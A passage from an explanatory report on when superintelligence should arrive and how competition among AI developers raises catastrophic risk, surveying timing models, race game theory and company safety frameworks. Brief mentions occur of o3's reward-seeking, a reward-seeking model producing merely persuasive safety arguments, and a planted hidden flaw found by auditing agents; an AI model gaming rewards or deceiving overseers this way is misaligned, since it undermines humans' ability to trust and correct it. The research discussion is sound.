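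At that time, Bostrom thought superintelligence was one of the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could help them survive the invention of self-replicating nanomachines. Inventing the nanomachines first would do little to make superintelligence safer. By 2014 he had become much warier of fast progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on his book, a big reason was that he judged the state risk of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. The principle of differential development therefore isn't enough on its own to determine whether to hurry.

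The principle suggests judging a developer by how much it speeds up safety work compared with capability research. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom's paper on whether AI developers should publish more of their work, gives one reason to expect capability research to gain more. Safety researchers would probably publish their work anyway, so more openness would mostly help capability research, and superintelligence would arrive with less of the safety work done.

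Current proposals try to improve the balance without stopping AI. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes recommendations that governments move computing power and skilled people towards new applications of AI, and speed up research that makes automated AI research safer or helps society withstand its effects.

### Whether safety research needs years or better models

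Some safety work takes years no matter how many people do it. Each step in developing a theory may depend on the one before, and observing how a model behaves over two years of use takes two years. Governments also need time to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with each other. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

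*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that most of this preparation could wait, because developers who had solved alignment could ask the superintelligence to help with everything else. That would leave less to do beforehand, but alignment itself might still take many years. Some other problems can't wait either. For instance, a law about who may control a superintelligence is hard to enforce on someone who already controls one.

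A better objection is that safety researchers can't do much of their work until they have models close to the dangerous ones. Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, for example, became much stronger later in training. Researchers with only an early version would have seen a much milder problem, and ten more years studying that version might not have helped them much.

In the 2017 paper, Bostrom also considered a safety mechanism that developers could design and test only once the rest of the system was working. If that work took six months, they would need to be able to pause for six months at the end, and arriving early wouldn't help with this.

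If most of the useful safety work has to happen in the last stage of development, whether that stage lasts three years or three months matters much more than whether superintelligence arrives in 2032 or 2035. On this view, deliberate pursuit is most worrying if it leads a company to use its best models to build their successors, since that could shorten the period in which safety research is most productive.

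### The hardware overhang argument

Some people think a delay would shorten the last stage. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which developers can divert large quantities of computing hardware to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended. Capabilities might then rise rapidly to the old trend, giving people little time to react to each new model.

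Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023 that it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and for progress after that to be slow. He thought an early arrival would help keep progress slow because fewer spare chips would exist. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production. The new chips would add to the spare supply he had wanted to keep small, unless developers used them as fast as factories made them.

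The size of the jump depends on how much computing power developers would gain during a pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 5.7-fold in five years. Gan cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Developers achieved most of that growth by spending more. At that pace, 5.7-fold growth takes 15 months, so a five-year pause could be followed by a jump worth about 15 months of normal growth, or much more if companies kept buying chips throughout the pause.

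The LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* says that people often don't specify what the overhang is supposed to prove. It could make a pause harmful or just less useful than it first appears, and only the first is a reason to oppose a pause on safety grounds. The post also treats a shortage of chips as strong evidence against a sudden jump to superintelligence. A commenter replied that three years of better chips would give developers 64 times as much computing for their money, assuming Nvidia quadruples performance every year. Nvidia's generations of graphics cards have come about two years apart, and quadrupling at that rate gives only an eightfold gain in three years.

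History gives little support to the overhang argument. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for cases in which progress jumped back to its old trend after a delay and found none. The most important question for AI, raised in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, is whether a company that resumed bigger training runs would continue at its old pace or catch up to where it would have been without the pause. The old pace is more likely if engineers have to learn from each model before they can train a larger one. But OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in early 2026 may have been catch-up.

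Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument entirely in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think racing ahead would be suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment. They argue that smoother progress would do little good if it still ended in superintelligence decades before anyone could control it.

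The overhang argument is mainly against pauses, so it isn't a direct reason to prefer deliberate pursuit of superintelligence to ordinary commerce. If companies gave up superintelligence as a goal but kept selling AI, their customers would still be using the chips. But a company that discovered a much better method could quickly move those chips from customers to research. Superintelligence could then arrive quite abruptly as a side effect of commerce, even without a pause.

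### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is mostly ageing. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes. The paper leaves out future generations.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's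 lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits assume a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at p and falls at a rate r, the wait that gives the longest average life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the present yearly death rate of 1/40 and m₁ is the later one of 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

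| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. They are also short when it is very slow, because people would die of old age while the risk hardly changed.

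In the earlier example, where a 20% risk halves every five years, the formula gives a wait of just over two years and a launch at a risk of about 15%. With a state risk of 1% a year, Binder's rule gave a wait of eight years and a launch at a risk of 7%. The results differ because Bostrom in effect treats ordinary death as a state risk of 2.5% a year. Ordinary deaths are a great loss, but humanity survives them. Bostrom's results therefore show how much extra risk might be worth accepting for longer lives, not that an earlier superintelligence is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

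The recommended wait can also change a lot with the assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table recommends launching immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the recommended wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the recommendation is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom's more detailed version adds a "safety windfall", a period of faster safety progress once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then at 25% a year for one year, and more slowly after that. Pausing for those 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

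Even in this version, reaching AGI sooner reduces safety somewhat. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, from 20% to about 15.5%. The 1.3-year pause then reduces it to about 8%. If AGI arrives immediately, the risk is 10.5% with the pause and 20% without it. The pause lowers the risk more than the five years do, so the plan is much more dangerous if competition prevents the pause, and Bostrom accepts that the leading developer's advantage is now only a few months. The windfall is also assumed rather than measured.

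Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignores future people and most of what living people care about. Few would accept a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live for a thousand years, and Häggström thinks that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. One reader commented on Bostrom's paper that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Another defended Bostrom, saying that most people put their living relatives far ahead of distant descendants.

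Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only the interests of existing people, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for later. That analysis would be more relevant to whether an earlier arrival is less safe.

### Whether AI helps safety research as much

AI could make up for an earlier arrival if it sped up safety research as much as capability research. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, a speedup that would be hard to match in safety research. Suppose AI can help with 60% of safety research and people have to do the other 40% at the old pace. To double the overall speed, AI would have to make that 60% go six times as fast, because 1/(0.4 + 0.6/6) = 2.

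AI helps most where answers are easy to check, as they are in parts of safety research. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted a hidden flaw in a model and asked AI agents to find it. A single agent identified the root cause in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Other safety work, such as designing new tests for AI, depends more on judgment, and models did badly at it in METR's trial.

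In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between experimental safety research and conceptual work, such as deciding whether an argument that a system is safe holds. He expects the experimental research to be easier to automate. People can see whether a new training method improves a model's scores, but they may not be able to tell a sound safety argument from a merely persuasive one. A model that seeks reward would then have a reason to produce arguments that are merely persuasive.

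Safety research may have one advantage because some of it needs little computing power. Extra AI labour might therefore run into a shortage of chips later than it would in capability research. Developers could also choose to give their best models more safety work. But Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger, so even doubling the number of experiments or papers wouldn't show that the risk was falling twice as fast.

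### When a later arrival would be safer

Suppose superintelligence would arrive in ten years through ordinary commerce and in seven with deliberate pursuit. If the step risk is 20% now and halves with every five years of safety work, it would be 5% after ten years and 7.6% after seven. The later arrival is safer in this example, but several things could change that.

The earlier arrival would be as safe as the later one if deliberate pursuit also made safety research 43% faster, since seven years of research would then achieve as much as ten. The later arrival could also lose its advantage if companies that gave up on superintelligence lost interest in safety too, and the risk then took more than about seven years to halve instead of five. This is a serious possibility, because the companies that expect to build superintelligence employ many of the people who study how to control it.

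A high state risk would also favour the earlier arrival, but in this example it would have to exceed about 0.9% a year, roughly ten times what Ord's figures imply. The threshold is lower than the 2.3% in the first example because the step risk is already small after seven years, so three more years of safety work remove less of it.

The premise fails if safety depends on how capable the available models are rather than how long people have worked on the problem. Researchers would learn the same things on the way to superintelligence whether they took seven years or ten. But they still need time to run experiments on each new model and act on the results, so the premise is most likely to hold if deliberate pursuit shortens the final stage before superintelligence, and least likely if it shortens only the earlier stages.

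## What competition adds to the risk

If safety research fell behind, a developer without rivals would lose only time by slowing down, but one with rivals could also lose customers, investors and any influence over what the winner does. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. In most of the models, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing its own choice alone. Researchers have to assume how dangerous AI is to build these models, so the models aren't independent evidence of that danger. They are useful for working out how the danger depends on the number of rivals, the size of the prize and what rivals know about each other. They can also help researchers work out whether competition is dangerous only when developers are aiming at superintelligence.

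### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

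A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks another team's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − D. It has two options:

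- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).
- It can cut its safety to just below s − D and win, which is worth almost s − D.

The second team has no reason to cut its safety as long as s − D is at most s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

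If the lead D is 0.2 and the enmity e is 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. A leader that tried a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. That would give the second team a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it lost. If e is 1, the winner's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A bigger lead makes the race safer, and at an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 can take every precaution and still win.

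The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. The paper's formulas give the following risks when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

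More teams usually make the race more dangerous, as does more information about where teams stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains little by cutting safety slightly, because the cut will rarely change who wins, but a leader that can see a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak team that takes big risks is less likely to win.

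This model also applies to teams that aren't trying to build superintelligence. They could be competing to sell a coding agent, as long as being first is valuable and cutting precautions endangers everyone. But an enmity close to 1 is hard to imagine in an ordinary market, where a company that comes second still has customers. It fits a developer that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner control of the future.

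The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. But some safety work, such as training an AI system to follow instructions, also improves the product, so companies have commercial reasons to do it even in a close race.

### Prizes at the end and income along the way

Real companies earn money before anyone wins the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this income in a model where companies need a certain number of rounds to achieve supremacy in some area of AI. The fastest company earns a modest income each round and a much larger prize at the end, and tied companies split the money. A company that ignores safety saves the cost of precautions and works s times as fast, but it has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out its gains. The simulated companies copy others that are doing well rather than working out the best strategy.

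When the final prize is close, it matters far more than the income. Two companies split the prize equally if both are safe or both are unsafe. Two unsafe companies get it s times as fast, but each loses its half with probability p. Both would therefore be better off safe if s × (1 − p) is less than 1, that is, if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe company takes the whole prize when it meets a safe one, so safe behaviour spreads through the population only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

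If ignoring safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those two values, companies would do better if they were all careful, but they end up copying the careless ones. The range is wider with more than two companies, and it remains even when some companies start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

When the final prize is far away, the income from each round matters more and safe companies usually do better. In the simulations, the final prize was worth 10,000 and each round's income was worth 4, so total income equals the prize when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. In a longer race, unsafe companies mostly disappear if setbacks are likely enough, or if they often get caught ignoring safety and lose that round's income.

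The contrast resembles the difference between racing for superintelligence and selling AI, and it suggests that companies can more easily be careful when their money comes from steady sales. But such a company can also believe that an enormous prize is near. Han and colleagues count unsafe development as the better outcome when the final prize is close and the chance of a setback is below the first threshold. That may be reasonable if the worst possible outcome is a company failing, but their payoffs cover only the companies, and a 30% chance of human extinction would be far too great a risk to take for faster products.

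### Why companies might race when they expect to lose

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. Suppose that AGI is worth 50 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even a firm that is certain to win expects to lose 10, because 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. But if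 a rival will build AGI with the same risk anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose 40.

This gives companies a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that slowed everyone could leave them all better off. Even without regulation, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too.

The effect of limiting resources such as computing power is less clear. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But fewer competitors would also concentrate power over AI, which is a separate danger.

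### Whether a worse catastrophe makes rivals more careful

It seems natural that companies would become more careful as the possible catastrophe got worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't. Two players are deciding whether to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and C the cost of a catastrophe to each player. The player that comes second keeps a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are then:

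- **First to deploy:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- **Second:** SπV − (1 − π)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)C, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], no matter how large C is. But going first has a positive expected payoff only when V is greater than [I + (1 − π)C]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player there deploys AGI despite expecting a net loss.

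Suppose the second player gets nothing, the chance of safety is 50%, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. Each player will deploy if AGI is worth more than 20, but the expected payoff is positive only if AGI is worth more than 120. If a catastrophe costs 200 instead, players still deploy above 20, but the expected payoff is positive only above 220. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, the range of values in which players deploy despite a negative expected payoff.

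Players who trust themselves more than their rivals are even more eager to go first. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, going first lowers the chance of losing 100 by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10, which equals the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize, however small. Tan calls this advantage the "saviour premium". It grows with the loss from a catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AGI may have the strongest reason to deploy it first.

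The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only under the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy immediately with the same chance of catastrophe. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both players would gain time for safety research and the harm would no longer cancel out.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that respond to each other and care only about profit. Each can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, which is set at 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

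The firms can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research, or they can race. If both race, they advance faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm paces itself while the other races, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with the disaster rate from racing, which the paper averages into a single number called the effective hazard:

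- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, the firms can't keep up permanent pacing, because the extra profit is worth the risk to them.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α**, racing and pacing can both last. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing can last and endless racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

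In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Measured against current profits, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. A firm that was slightly ahead and slowed down until its rival caught up would get 0.340. Racing is therefore worth about 1.5% more than slowing down alone, which is enough to keep both firms racing even though both would do better under permanent pacing.

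In Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike in Tan's, a large enough shared risk stops the race. Tan's assumptions seem more realistic for the final step, if deploying the first superintelligence would give one developer permanent control. Fudenberg and Koh's are more realistic for the years before that, when companies release many models and can watch each other.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

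Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. If a rival can see only released models, a firm can pretend to pace itself while racing in secret, and keep the lead it gains. In the same example with a constant hazard of 0.9, racing against a rival that never found out would be worth 0.417, more than the 0.400 from pacing. Pacing can therefore last in this example only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay before rivals find out. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long that delay is.

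This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterwards, so knowing that a rival is close behind only gives the leader a reason to cut its precautions. When companies can keep adjusting their speed, they can also use information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

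Even then, more openness isn't always better. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that only further progress creates risk. A firm has a reason to continue as long as more capability raises its profits proportionally faster than it raises the chance of disaster. After that, each firm prefers to stop if the other does.

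If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each trusts the other to be rational, neither goes past that point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, the firms can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. But faster news also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can therefore prevent an early stop, until it is fast enough to make stopping work again.

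### Gan's estimate of how much the contest matters

These models explain why companies might race, but most don't estimate how much difference racing would make. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives numerical estimates for a race between three companies competing for commercial leadership. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

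Each company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The main equations say the following in words:

- **Progress** equals the research productivity of current models times the square root of the computing power used for capability research. Quadrupling that computing power therefore doubles the pace. Models are ten times as productive at the end of the period as at the start.
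- **Monthly risk** is the state risk from current models plus the step risk of each new improvement, reduced by everything safety researchers have learned. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the risk at each later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.
- **A company's payoff** is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe, times a discount for delay, times the value of its existing business plus its expected winnings.

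A lead makes a company more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

A company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough risk. If a common rule slows all three companies equally, none falls behind, and each loses only 0.25% a month to discounting. A company that slows down alone also loses part of its chance of winning, which raises its total loss to 2.75% a month, and its delay affects only a third of the industry's risk. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three companies would be worth at least three times that loss, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

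| | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

More competitors would also shorten the race and raise the risk. Two racing companies would take about 28 months to build superintelligence, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance.

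Racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points compared with a common rule, because companies compete for the prize and each neglects the risk it imposes on the others. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. If companies instead start by counting all the risk they create, the chance falls to 33%, and then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. The order matters because each cause makes the other worse. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the difference to the contest. In a second scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share is 44%.

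One company's restraint would achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut the share of their computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if all three slowed. This is less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that rivals slow down in response to a convincing commitment. In Gan's model, a little restraint might even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with their existing businesses.

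Open publication does much better in Gan's model. If every company published its capability discoveries immediately, all their research would advance one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so each would have the same reason to slow down as under a common rule. But companies might publish late or keep their best ideas secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published. The model also covers only the danger from misalignment, so it leaves out criminals who could use the same discoveries. Bostrom, by contrast, expected openness to speed up capability research. Both effects are plausible, and the slowdown in Gan's model depends on companies losing interest in research that gives them no lead.

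Gan also uses the model to assess the White House safety accord of September 2026. The accord provides for controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it leaves the reasons for racing in place. In the model, if the accord led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety research would lower the chance to about 4%.

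These results look more precise than they are because the key inputs are judgments. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies were racing that hard for commercial reasons, but it can't show that they are racing.

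The method also fails under some reasonable assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even without competition. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5–10%, although they don't cover a race at full speed. The companies' payoffs leave out income from customers during the race, which understates what they would lose by waiting nearly six years. The general finding that a common rule works much better than one company's restraint is more believable than any of the percentages.

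### How people behave in games and experiments

The companies in most of these models calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Real people might cooperate more, or panic and do worse. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran over four years. The players lead AI companies and governments, choose which technologies to develop and negotiate with each other. Races often destabilised the game. Players reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

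The game is more realistic than a set of equations, but the results are the organisers' observations rather than measurements from a controlled experiment. The players also knew the game was about the dangers of AI. That may have made them more careful than real executives, though real executives would have far more to lose.

Laboratory experiments on climate change provide better-controlled evidence about shared catastrophes. In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave 180 students €40 each and divided them into groups of six. Each group had to pay €120 into a common fund over ten rounds. If it failed, its members faced a known probability of losing whatever money they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

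A higher risk therefore made people more careful, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But half of the groups failed even when the risk was 90%. At that risk, a member who paid a fair share would keep €20, while members of a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 each.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a related experiment with 400 students in 2012. Groups usually avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, and almost always failed when they knew only a range. AI companies are more like the groups that knew only a range, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to become uncontrollable. Neither experiment rewarded participants for getting ahead of the others, and such a reward would presumably make cooperation harder.

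### If the prize is market leadership

Like the production web, the races in these models can be dangerous even if no one wants superintelligence. The danger requires only that more capable AI earns more money and puts everyone at risk. But a contest for a market is usually less fierce than a contest for control of the future, because the loser still has a business.

In all three models, the risk depends heavily on how much worse it is to lose the race than to win it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 causes a disaster 80% of the time if losing is as bad as a disaster, but only 20% of the time if losing is a quarter as bad. In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears if the second player keeps about 46% of the value. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 49% if the prize makes up a quarter of what the companies have at stake, 75% if it makes up half,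 and 81% if it makes up three-quarters.

So far, the AI market seems to have room for several successful companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both multiplied their revenue in the same years, and customers can switch when a rival releases a better model. If companies expected this to continue, they could accept being a few months late. Pursuing superintelligence makes the race more dangerous if it leads companies to believe that whoever comes second will be left with nothing. A dedicated group such as Safe Superintelligence has no pressure to rush for sales, but it also has no other business to fall back on, so in Gan's model it would have more reason to race.

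Companies could also make the prize smaller on purpose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a promise that the winner will give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, losing is as bad as a disaster, and companies think giving money to good causes is a fifth as bad. If they all promise to give away half, the risk falls from 80% to 64%. They could agree that the promise takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so nobody would have to go first. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

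A smaller prize doesn't help if companies fail to notice the danger. The companies in all these models know the risk and take it into account. A company that isn't expecting superintelligence may do neither, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when they think the risk is low. Aiming at superintelligence gives a company more reason to race, but perhaps also more reason to accept a common limit on speed.

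## What developers have said and done under competition

If competition makes AI developers careless, their behaviour should show some of it. It may also show what they are competing for. A company that mainly wants sales has a reason to hurry its releases, because nobody pays for a model that is still in testing. One that mainly wants superintelligence can wait longer, since its own researchers can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Most frontier developers want both, so their behaviour is rarely clear evidence of either goal.

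### Testing times and escape clauses

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its release. Someone who had tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months and recalled that some dangerous abilities emerged only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure to keep up with rivals, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work faster. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date.

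These reports rely on unnamed sources, and faster testing isn't always worse. Still, testers who have a week will probably miss problems that take two months to find. The hurry looks commercial, because another month of testing would have kept o3 from customers while OpenAI's researchers could have gone on using it. Testing time before release is therefore a poor measure of caution about superintelligence, since the company may already have used a model for research for months.

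Most frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will require if they find them. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

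Anthropic had a similar provision in its framework, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk if a rival was already being reckless. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more dangerous model until adequate safeguards were ready. The new version committed it to delay development if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone.

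The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reason this way, expecting to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. A company that sold only coding agents could do the same, so the clauses are evidence of rivalry but offer little evidence about the goal of building superintelligence. They also give each company a published reason to lower its safeguards if a rival does so first.

### Grades from outsiders

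The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. Its index of December 2025 gave these overall grades:

| Company | Grade | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Safe "powerful" or "transformative" AI |
| OpenAI | C+ | Superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | C | AGI |
| xAI | D | Understanding the universe |
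| Z.ai | D | AGI |
| Meta | D | Superintelligence |
| DeepSeek | D | AGI |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Superintelligence |

A company's goal doesn't predict its grade very well. OpenAI shares the top grade, and two companies that aim for AGI did no better than Meta. The panel gave no company more than a D on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people. The institute campaigns against superintelligence. Its grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a secretive company could be safer than it looks.

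SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management in July 2025 and reached a similar view of the leaders. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The two graders disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind is more careful, which suggests that differences in the middle of these rankings don't mean much.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

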